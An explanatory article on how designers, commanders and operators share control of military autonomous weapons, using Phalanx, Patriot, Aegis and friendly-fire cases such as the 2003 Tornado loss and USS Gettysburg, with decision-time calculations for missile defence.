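# Pre-programmed or user-adjustable behaviour in military robots, from missile defence to armed drones

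## Who decides what a weapon does, and when

A military robot is a weapon that can carry out some part of an attack without a person directing it at that moment. The term covers missile defence systems such as the American Patriot and the ship-borne Aegis, gun turrets that protect ships and bases, armed drones, and loitering munitions, which fly over an area until a target appears and destroy themselves in the attack. Such weapons have existed since the first homing torpedoes of the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), drew on a dataset of 381 systems with autonomous functions, some in service and some still in development. These weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that engineers developed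 the Phalanx and Goalkeeper, rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship, without it in the 1970s.

Any military robot's behaviour in an attack follows from decisions that people made earlier or make on the spot. An engineer wrote the rule for telling a missile from an airliner, an officer chose the area to defend, and an operator may have had a few seconds to stop the attack. How the decisions are divided among these people, who may never meet, affects who can prevent a mistake and how late they can still do so.

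### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to attacking it or letting it go. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list ten or so separate tasks within it, from tracking a target to timing the detonation. Five steps are enough for most purposes:

1. Detect. A radar, camera or other sensor picks up an object, and the weapon begins to track it.
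2. Classify. Software compares the signal with stored patterns and assigns the object to a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile.
3. Decide. A person or a programmed rule settles whether to attack this object, and whether to attack others first.
4. Fire. The weapon releases a shot or a missile, which may then steer itself to the target.
5. Abort. Someone, or a built-in safety rule, calls off the attack before the shot or, with some weapons, after it.

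A person may take part in some of these steps and not others. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. A radar detects the aircraft and a computer presents it as a possible target. The pilot never sees it, and judges from its height, speed and identification signals whether to attack. The machine therefore does the detecting and much of the classifying, while the pilot decides and fires. There is no fifth step, because the missile steers itself after launch and the pilot cannot call it back. The latest Tomahawk cruise missile in their account does have a fifth step, because its controllers can use a radio link to send it to a different target in flight. A decision point is a place in the engagement where a person can still change what the weapon does, and the fighter pilot's last one comes at launch.

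### Three moments, and who acts at each

Designers can settle these steps when they build the weapon, producing fixed behaviour that the user cannot change. Users can settle them before a mission through settings, which are rules, limits or thresholds they can change without reprogramming the weapon. People can also leave some decisions, such as whether to fire, hold or abort, until the engagement itself.

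*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer scheme from a United Nations expert group, with phases numbered 0 to 5. Phases 0 to 2 belong to the design moment and run from the first technical requirements through research to testing and legal review. Phase 3 covers training, standing procedures and mission planning. Phase 4 begins when someone activates the weapon and ends when the attack ends. In phase 5 the users assess the results, which gives everyone concerned a chance to change a setting or a design before the next use.

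Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer, examines the same three stages of a weapon's life in a series of articles, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises who acts at each. Designers choose the software architecture, any training data, and the layout of the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and, if so, where, against which kinds of target and for how long. Operators guide and monitor the weapon, and stop an attack that is going wrong.

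The state that buys a weapon also helps decide what it does. It can write the requirements, run the acceptance tests and arrange the training, and it has to check that the weapon is lawful. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, humans have the most control during political decisions and early research, and responsibility later shifts to testing and to preparing the people who will use the weapon. The buying state and the designer also decide which limits will be adjustable, such as whether a commander can shorten the time the weapon stays active.

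Some decisions are made in two stages. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of fail-safe mechanisms. The designer builds in a function that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it strays outside its limits, and the users set those limits before launch.

### A gun at a gate

An invented example illustrates the three moments. An army camp has an automatic gun at its main gate. The manufacturer has welded metal stops to the mounting so the barrel can swing 60 degrees to either side but cannot point back at the barracks. Each morning the duty officer uses a screen to mark the zone the gun will guard, which today is a stretch of road between 50 and 150 metres out. When a vehicle enters the zone, the gun sounds a warning, then opens fire eight seconds later if the vehicle is still coming. A guard in the gatehouse can halt fire by pressing a button.

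At eleven o'clock a bakery van arrives a day early, and the driver does not hear the warning. The metal stops do not protect the van because it is right in front of the gun. The duty officer could have suspended the zone for the delivery, but nobody had announced it. That leaves the guard, who has eight seconds to notice the van, recognise it and press the button. At 18 kilometres an hour, the van covers 40 metres in that time.

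Suppose instead that a software fault swings the barrel towards the barracks. The guard may be looking at the road, and the zone on the officer's screen may be useless because it depends on the same software. The welded steel would still stop the barrel, at any hour and whoever is on duty. But it protects against only this one danger, and it would also block the gun if attackers came from behind.

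Armies keep real sentry guns under tighter control than this. Boulanin and colleagues found that when such a gun detects a target, it passes control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) knew of no sentry gun in use that fired without specific authorisation, but said commercial developers had already offered versions that could. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting reports about one South Korean model.

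### Changing a rule and approving a shot

The duty officer who redraws the zone and the guard with the button both control the gun. The officer sets a rule for every vehicle that comes up the road that day, including some the officer never imagined, while the guard decides only about the van now in view. Much confusion in this field comes from using the same words for both kinds of control. Schraagen notes that "target selection" can mean specifying target parameters in software, long before any attack, or picking out a target once the weapon is active. The claim that humans select the targets may therefore be true in the first sense and false in the second.

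An adjustable weapon may therefore still act with no human input once someone has set it. If the guard leaves, the gate gun is still adjustable, and it will fire on the van. Similarly, operators of the warship guns set the minimum and maximum speed and the angles of approach that count as a threat. Once activated, the gun searches for, tracks and fires on anything that fits those settings, which Schraagen notes can include a friendly object. Someone normally watches and can shut the gun down, but it can fire without that person.

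The Netherlands has argued that people can control an attack by controlling the rule the weapon follows. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, the Dutch position is that people exercise control in a "wider loop" if they retain control of the targeting criteria, even if the weapon has no button to confirm or abort. Critics call this "set and forget". Schraagen leans towards the Dutch side and sees no difference in kind between a guided missile fired at one target and a loitering munition sent to look for a class of targets, because people programmed the parameters of both. The ICRC does distinguish between them, by asking whether a person chooses the specific target. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) says the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

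How far the two views differ depends a good deal on how tight the weapon's settings are. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. It would follow any propeller, but the submarine's crew had aimed it at a particular ship and it had little chance of finding another, so in practice the crew chose the target when they set the weapon. If a torpedo with the same seeker could search a whole shipping lane for a day, the crew would be choosing only a kind of target. The Dutch argument is convincing for the Wren but much less so for this second torpedo, although both follow the same rule.

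### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator's role in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person before it continues. For a weapon, this is semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the operator approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. This is automatic mode, in which the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the machine is running.

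The gate gun has a guard on the loop. If its program made it wait for the guard's approval, the guard would be in the loop. If the guard were locked out of the gatehouse, nobody would be in or on the loop. The sensor, the zone and the metal stops would be the same in all three cases. Some weapons switch between such arrangements during a single mission, which engineers call sliding autonomy.

Boulanin and colleagues describe three degrees to which a person can be in the loop: the person picks every target, picks from a list the machine has drawn up, or approves a target the machine has picked. In their fourth case, the machine picks and attacks the target and the person can only veto, which puts the person on the loop. They warn that if the person approves targets only as a formality, the weapon is in effect autonomous, whatever its owners call it.

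Some specialists want to stop using the term "loop" to describe human control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that "human in the loop" suggests a continuous oversight that many ordinary weapons have never had, and that it blurs the commander who authorises an attack with the operator who carries it out. He is a former Pentagon official whose office revised the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment but not a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. Both have a point. The terms still help to describe what an operator can do during an engagement, but they leave out who wrote the rules and who set the limits, and the important decisions are often made at those stages.

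*Automation* and *autonomy* are harder to define. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons and related terms. These definitions differ on basic points. In NATO's usage, an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable result, while an autonomous system pursues a goal within defined limits, by a course of action that may be unpredictable. A looser and very common usage calls a machine autonomous if it performs a task without human input, however simple the task. A landmine, in SIPRI's simplified description, follows one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. It is automated in NATO's usage but autonomous in the looser one, since nobody intervenes after laying it. NATO's distinction depends on how well people can foresee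 what the machine will do, and the looser usage depends on whether anyone has to take part. In both usages, "autonomous" describes a function better than a whole weapon, because a drone may navigate on its own while a person decides every shot.

### What designers know and what users know

Designers can work without the pressure of combat. They can test a weapon, correct its faults, retest it, and ask a lawyer about the result. But they cannot know exactly where and when someone will use it, or whose vehicle might be involved. Users know a great deal about the situation, but they have little time to make decisions, and most have only a limited understanding of the machine. A policy paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) states that manufacturers may be cut off from the places where armies fight, and that commanders and operators do not understand how the system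 reaches its decisions.

More testing and more careful operators help only so far. Trabucco concedes in her summary for Just Security that no testing programme can anticipate every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. Operators tire, lose concentration, and come to trust the machine too much. She concludes that they have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, although public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard.

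Designers also influence the operator's choice without making it. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, an earlier essay by Trabucco, imagines an armed drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires anyway with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The example raises the question of whether the operator had control, but it also involves earlier decisions. Someone had built or set the drone to treat silence as consent, and a planner had allowed it to strike in remote areas. The wording on the screen matters too, because an operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may act differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it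 is not.

There is some disagreement about when human control matters most. Trabucco thinks that a commander's limits on a mission can do more than a last-minute intervention. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where people can judge a specific attack. These positions overlap, because the controls that Boulanin and colleagues want at the point of use include limits on targets, area and duration, and a commander can set many of these shortly before the attack. At that stage, a commander often has hours to decide rather than the operator's seconds, and knows the place better than any designer could. But settings go out of date, as when the duty officer drew the zone at the gate with good information at seven in the morning and the van was on the road by eleven.

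## What is fixed and what is set in missile and air defence

At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and many of these systems can run a whole engagement without a person. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how they work: a radar finds and tracks objects, a command module identifies them and sets the order of attack, and launchers or guns fire. The differences relevant to this section are mostly in the command module, whose software contains rules that the crew may or may not be able to change.

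### Phalanx, a gun with one job

The Phalanx, a gun mounted on warships, is the real weapon most like the gate gun. It has been in service since 1980, and Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 850 sold. Its designers fixed the sequence of searching, tracking and firing, but the crew sets which speeds and angles of approach count as a threat. The crew also chooses between a manual mode, in which an operator authorises firing, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only watch the gun or shut it down.

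Official descriptions of the Phalanx can be hard to interpret. Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, named it among the few defensive weapons that find their own targets, but added that a human had to authorise the release of weapons even with these. That is true of a ship that uses only manual mode, but in automatic mode it is true only if switching the gun on counts as authorising every burst that follows.

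The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, nevertheless wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, seem to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. This is plausible for a ship alone at sea, since almost anything that flies straight at the hull at missile speed is a missile. The crew has to know when that stops being true, for instance because friendly aircraft are using the same approach.

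### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot protects an area rather than a single ship and operates in far more crowded airspace. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces many of Patriot's problems to logic its designers took from an older weapon. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

The older weapon was Safeguard, the first American system to enter service against ballistic missiles. It was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once people had authorised it to engage, the computer ran the battle more or less on its own. Hawley considers this reasonable for that mission, because very little friendly traffic flies at that height and people would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war.

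Safeguard served only briefly in the 1970s before the United States gave it up in an early arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union, but its engagement logic survived. An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the algorithms for Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard's.

Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer gives more help than it did in the earlier Hawk missile system, but an operator still has to approve each shot. Automatic mode was a much bigger change, and Hawley's main complaint is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where operators can influence the computer's logic during an engagement. Operators can choose whether to give the computer control of an engagement, and Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle shows that they can also abort a missile in flight.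 But they have little means of making the computer more cautious about one kind of object or one part of the sky.

The weakness was apparent before Patriot entered service in 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies Hawley worked on suggested that it could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough for use against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. Automatic mode stayed in the weapon anyway, because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

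So only an instruction kept crews out of automatic mode, and the Army could change that far more easily than it could redesign the weapon. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot some ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley accepts that they had a good reason, because engaging a ballistic missile is too complex, and the time too short, for a person to take part in each step.

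The Army left that war convinced that automatic mode worked. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, although Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the share below 9 per cent. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. Over the following years the Army cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

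### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

A Patriot battery's radar began tracking the Tornado just after it started its descent. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and their screen displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The object now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement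 allowed.

The board found that earlier decisions had made this outcome more likely. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a fighter coming in to land. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts explain that with tighter criteria, the software may miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle. A designer who does not know where the weapon will be used has reason to choose broad criteria, but the people planning the war knew which enemy they faced. This is a good argument for letting users adjust the criteria for each region.

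Users had also left gaps in the battery's setup. Coalition aircraft could answer an encrypted IFF query (Mode 4) or a simpler unencrypted one (Mode 1). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore saw little of the wider air picture, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning.

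This left the decision to fire. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made it. The crew had about a minute, much longer than the few seconds that Bode and Watts say a Patriot operator typically has to veto an engagement. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. The human decision added almost nothing to the computer's classification, even though the crew had some time to make it.

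### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a chance to recheck targets before Patriot fired. Automatic mode did not provide one, so they improvised by having the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify objects in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. This type of interceptor destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it approaches. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker instead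 found a US Navy F-18, which the interceptor hit, killing the pilot.

Each of the two settings made sense by itself. Bringing a launcher to ready is harmless in semi-automatic mode, because an operator still has to approve the shot, but in automatic mode it removes the last obstacle to firing. While the launchers were on standby, the battery would hold its fire in either mode, so its behaviour didn't remind the tactical director which mode it was in. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or did not remember it under pressure. Commanders had added a decision point without making sure that the person using it understood what it did.

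An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and that those who fired on the false track may never have known for certain that they were engaging the F-18.

Classification errors led to both losses. The rules of engagement allowed the first crew to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and in the second case, the system's mode allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles. Both permissions applied to anything the computer labelled as such a missile, including a friendly aircraft labelled by mistake.

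A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended and stopped at least eight. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, in a region with about 60 Patriot batteries. If software misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The task force concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with crews trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

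It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, had immediately withdrawn their authority to fire, even in self-defence, so that every shot needed its specific approval. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the policy was never tested.

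The Army later added checks to the firing decision and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

In the late 1960s the Pentagon considered but decided against combining the Army programme that became Patriot with the Navy programme that became Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy commander, finds that the two systems detect and classify targets in very similar ways but that their crews use them very differently.

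An Aegis crew writes some of the weapon's rules itself. Operators enter "doctrine statements" at a console, each of them an if-then rule about the objects that the radar is tracking. The "if" part can refer to:

- the object's position, such as its range, bearing and altitude;
- its motion, such as its course and speed, whether it is inbound, and how close it will pass;
- its identity and its response to an IFF query;
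- whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

In an invented, much simplified example, a statement might classify an object as a hostile missile if it is in the air, inbound, faster than 200 metres a second, lower than 300 metres and does not respond when queried. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the likely threats in the region and writes statements to suit them. The crew should update the statements when the ship moves to another region. The Tornado board wanted Patriot to be tailored in much the same way. In a war with one country, Patriot had used a definition of an anti-radiation missile based on threats worldwide.

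Aegis can carry an engagement through to launch without human intervention, but the US Navy normally requires human approval, and crews write this requirement into the doctrine statements. Crews can also disable the missile launchers with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a physical switch with a key. Like the metal stops on the gate gun, it is a physical barrier rather than another rule in the software, but the crew can remove it by turning the key.

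Montgomery interviewed combat systems operators about why the Navy keeps this pause. They regarded a decision to kill as the captain's responsibility, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire while they merely watched. A radar in turbulent air, or near a cluttered coast, can show false objects and miss real ones. The operators also poorly understood how the doctrine statements interact. For the lack of trust, Montgomery cites a former air defence instructor, who would have seen many crews, but the interviews cannot show how common that distrust is.

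For example, the crew might add a second statement that exempts everything in the corridor the carrier's own aircraft use to return. An enemy missile flying low along the corridor would then fit both statements, as would a friendly jet with a dead transponder. The crew has to know which statement takes precedence and whether that is right in both cases. Ten statements make 45 pairs to check this way, and twenty make 190.

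### What the crews need to know

The three weapons still in use divide the decisions differently, and their crews need different knowledge as a result.

| Weapon | Fixed by the designer | Set by the user beforehand | Left to the engagement | What the crew most needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The sequence from search to firing | Mode, and the speeds and angles that count as a threat | Approving fire in manual mode, or shutting the gun down in automatic | Which friendly objects would fit the limits |
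| Patriot | The engagement logic of automatic mode | Mode, launcher status and IFF codes | Approving, stopping or aborting a shot | When the classification may be wrong, and how mode and launcher status combine |
| Aegis | The radar and the software that applies the rules | Doctrine statements and the Fire Inhibit Switch | The captain's decision to fire | How the statements interact, and whether they still suit the region |

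Patriot's coarse switch is easy to operate, but a crew needs deep knowledge of the system to judge when automatic mode is making a mistake. Aegis lets the crew correct a rule that does not suit the region, but the crew must then do part of a designer's work, with less time and fewer chances to test the result than a designer has. The Aegis arrangement seems better for a weapon that moves between regions, provided that the crew is trained to write the rules and has time to check them before they are needed.

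Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that armed forces underestimate this need for training. They tend to assume that more automated weapons require less expertise, but he found that they often require more. He argues that if a crew is too poorly trained to intervene sensibly, the weapon is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in. The Army's own board criticised the training before 2003 for its "rote drills". Hawley thinks such drills make crews, like software, likely to fail in unexpected situations, and would rather give them hard cases that do not follow the script. Even good training has limits in a job that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the human-factors inquiry into the 2003 losses, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

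The way the Pentagon buys weapons makes it harder to put decision points in the right places. It sets detailed requirements first and does most of the serious testing when the design is nearly complete. By the time experienced crews can try the weapon and discover that they need, for example, a second look before it fires, there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Crews then have to make do with the existing controls, as Patriot's commanders did with the launchers.

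Hawley still wants some weapons to have a highly automatic mode. In a saturation attack, with more missiles than operators can handle one by one, a crew that distrusts the computer and keeps interfering could be as dangerous as one that trusts it blindly. Montgomery goes further and argues that the Navy's pause for human approval is becoming dangerous as supersonic anti-ship missiles spread. Automatic modes would still need good information about what is in the sky.

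### USS Gettysburg

Detailed rules and a human decision to fire do not always prevent disaster. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread their displays and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In the early hours of 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

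Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier group with drones and missiles, and the cruiser had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Navy investigators released their findings a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they attributed the decision to shoot to the captain. A person therefore decided to fire after the jet had been classified as a missile. The captain had a poor understanding of the situation, and his team in the combat information centre could not help him regain an accurate one.

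The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the crew on watch did not know it was out that night. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. Observers on board thought all the friendly aircraft were back, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly".

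Neither account mentions a fault in the ship's doctrine statements. The case still matters for settings because a doctrine statement can refer to IFF. An aircraft's failure to answer is evidence that it may be hostile only if the equipment that receives the answer is working. A crew that does not know the equipment has failed cannot adjust its rules, or its own judgment, to allow for the failure.

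The crew could not repair some of the faults. The Navy discovered that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. But the crew could have compensated for a fault it knew about. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. A Navy statement in Janes cites too little joint training with the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who would challenge a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

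Air Force Times reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch.

Later friendly-fire cases have less to do with how crews set air defence systems. An American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, and the investigation is still open, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Toropin also writes that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, but *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti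 fighter jet fired the missiles.

### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems, used by at least 60 states, to find out whether the problems of Patriot and Aegis are typical. They divided them into 11 short-range weapons such as the Phalanx, 11 area defences such as Patriot, and six defences against ballistic missiles. The systems came from the leading developers of autonomous weapons and from every period since the 1970s. Bode and Watts deliberately included some that others regard as unproblematic, such as the Phalanx, and some that had shot down airliners.

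The entries are in a companion document, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021). Its contents page lists 27 systems and omits Iron Dome. Each entry covers the system's history, range, targets, upgrades and automatic functions. Where they could find figures, the researchers added two rough measures of how hard a system would be to supervise: how quickly it can go from detecting a target to attacking it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once.

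They drew on manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases, and acknowledge the weaknesses of this material. Many capabilities are secret. Manufacturers may exaggerate, and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. Brochures use "autonomous" in different senses, sometimes meaning only that a battery can operate apart from the rest of the network. The rules of engagement are also mostly unknown, so militaries may seldom or never use a system's automatic mode.

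Some entries need careful reading. The entry for the French Crotale missile system lists the operator as having only a time-limited veto, but the sentence it quotes in support is about automated detection and tracking and the operator's ability to override the software's choice of sensor, not about a veto over firing. The entry for the Russian AK-630M naval gun describes it as needing no human supervision, but also as supervised by a human operator from a command centre. Both could be true if the first describes what the gun can do and the second how crews normally use it.

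Bode and Watts find that states have handed tasks to machines through successive upgrades, and that operators have moved from active control to supervision. The designers of an Indian ballistic missile defence system have described it as so automated that it may need a person only to abort an interception. Israel's Arrow can also run in automatic mode in certain circumstances. Bode and Watts argue that operators' roles are now both minimal and impossibly complex, and that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm about how little human control is acceptable. They want international law to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's judgment.

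The catalogue supports the first part of this argument better than the second. It documents what machines can do, but norms concern what people consider appropriate, and for that the researchers rely more on their case studies. They examined four systems in detail, all involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft, and did not compare these with cases where an operator stopped a mistake. The catalogue also has no heading for what a crew can adjust, so a weapon with tight, well-chosen limits could have almost the same entry as one with a single switch.

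Five of the short-range systems, including the Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, reportedly take about six seconds from detection to attack in automatic mode. An operator supervising one of them therefore has at most about six seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack. The Russian S-400, an area defence system, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Crews operating in manual mode may take longer.

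## How short warning times move decisions to an earlier moment

The six to ten seconds in Watts and Bode's catalogue are the time a weapon needs to act. The time available depends on the attack, especially on how far away the defenders can detect a missile and how many others arrive with it. The time left for a person to decide can be calculated from these figures, and if it is too short, the decision has to be made before the engagement.

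### A time budget for a warship

Start with the warning time, which here runs from the moment the radar can first detect a missile to the last moment at which the ship can safely hit it. Subtract the time the computer needs to track the missile and the time the interceptor needs to reach it. If several missiles arrive at once and one person has to consider each of them, divide the remainder by their number:

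*decision time per missile = (warning time − tracking time − interceptor flight time) ÷ number of missiles*

In this illustrative example, a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The Earth's curvature hides the missile until it reaches the radar horizon, about 27.6 kilometres away. A standard approximation gives this distance by multiplying the sum of the square roots of the two heights, in metres, by 4.12. The computer takes 8 seconds to track the missile. The captain wants to hit it no closer than 5 kilometres from the ship, and an interceptor flying at 1 kilometre a second needs 5 seconds to travel that far.

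| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time, from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75 s | 25 s |
| Tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Interceptor flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for a decision, one missile | 62 s | 12 s |
| Left for each of four missiles | 16 s | 3 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to about a fifth, because tracking and interception take 13 seconds at either speed. Twelve seconds is enough to read a label on a screen and press a button, but three seconds is hardly enough to find the right label. The crew could approve all four shots with one press, but they would then be making a single judgement about four objects, one of which might be a friendly jet.

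The crew has even less time if the captain wants to be able to fire a second shot should the first one miss. If it takes two seconds to see whether the first shot hit, the crew still has 53 seconds before it must fire that shot at the slower missile. Against the faster one, the crew would have to fire about a second before the computer had finished tracking. A computer that needed only 5 seconds for tracking would leave just enough time for a second shot, provided that the crew waited no more than about two seconds before firing the first.

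Defenders can get more warning time, but somebody would have to order a radar aircraft into the air before the attack. At 3,000 metres, its radar could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres away. If the aircraft could pass the track to the ship, the crew would have about four minutes to consider the faster missile instead of 12 seconds.

### Golden Dome and the first three minutes

A long-range ballistic missile gives far more warning than a sea-skimming one, but how much of that warning people can use depends on where in its flight the defenders try to hit it. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, puts the boost phase, when the motors are burning and the warhead is still attached, at about 3 minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes, and the present American system attacks it there, which leaves officers time to confer.

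The United States now also wants to attack missiles in the boost phase. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence, soon renamed Golden Dome, which was to include interceptors in space "capable of boost-phase intercept". FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces such proposals to a 1961 Air Force programme. APS's *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a 2026 physics meeting, gives two reasons for the current plan: countermeasures are a serious problem for interceptors that attack in mid-flight, and boost-phase interceptors on land, ships or aircraft cannot reach the missile in time from safe positions.

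Even with interceptors in orbit, allowing time for a human decision means buying more of them. In another invented example, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track a launch, and an orbiting interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second. The interceptor then has 135 seconds to hit the missile before its motors stop, so it can reach one up to 540 kilometres away. If an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, that reach falls to 420 kilometres. The area an interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so the defenders would need about 65 per cent more interceptors for the same coverage. The people who pay for the system would therefore decide, years before any launch, how much time an officer has to approve a shot.

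### The American rule on human decisions

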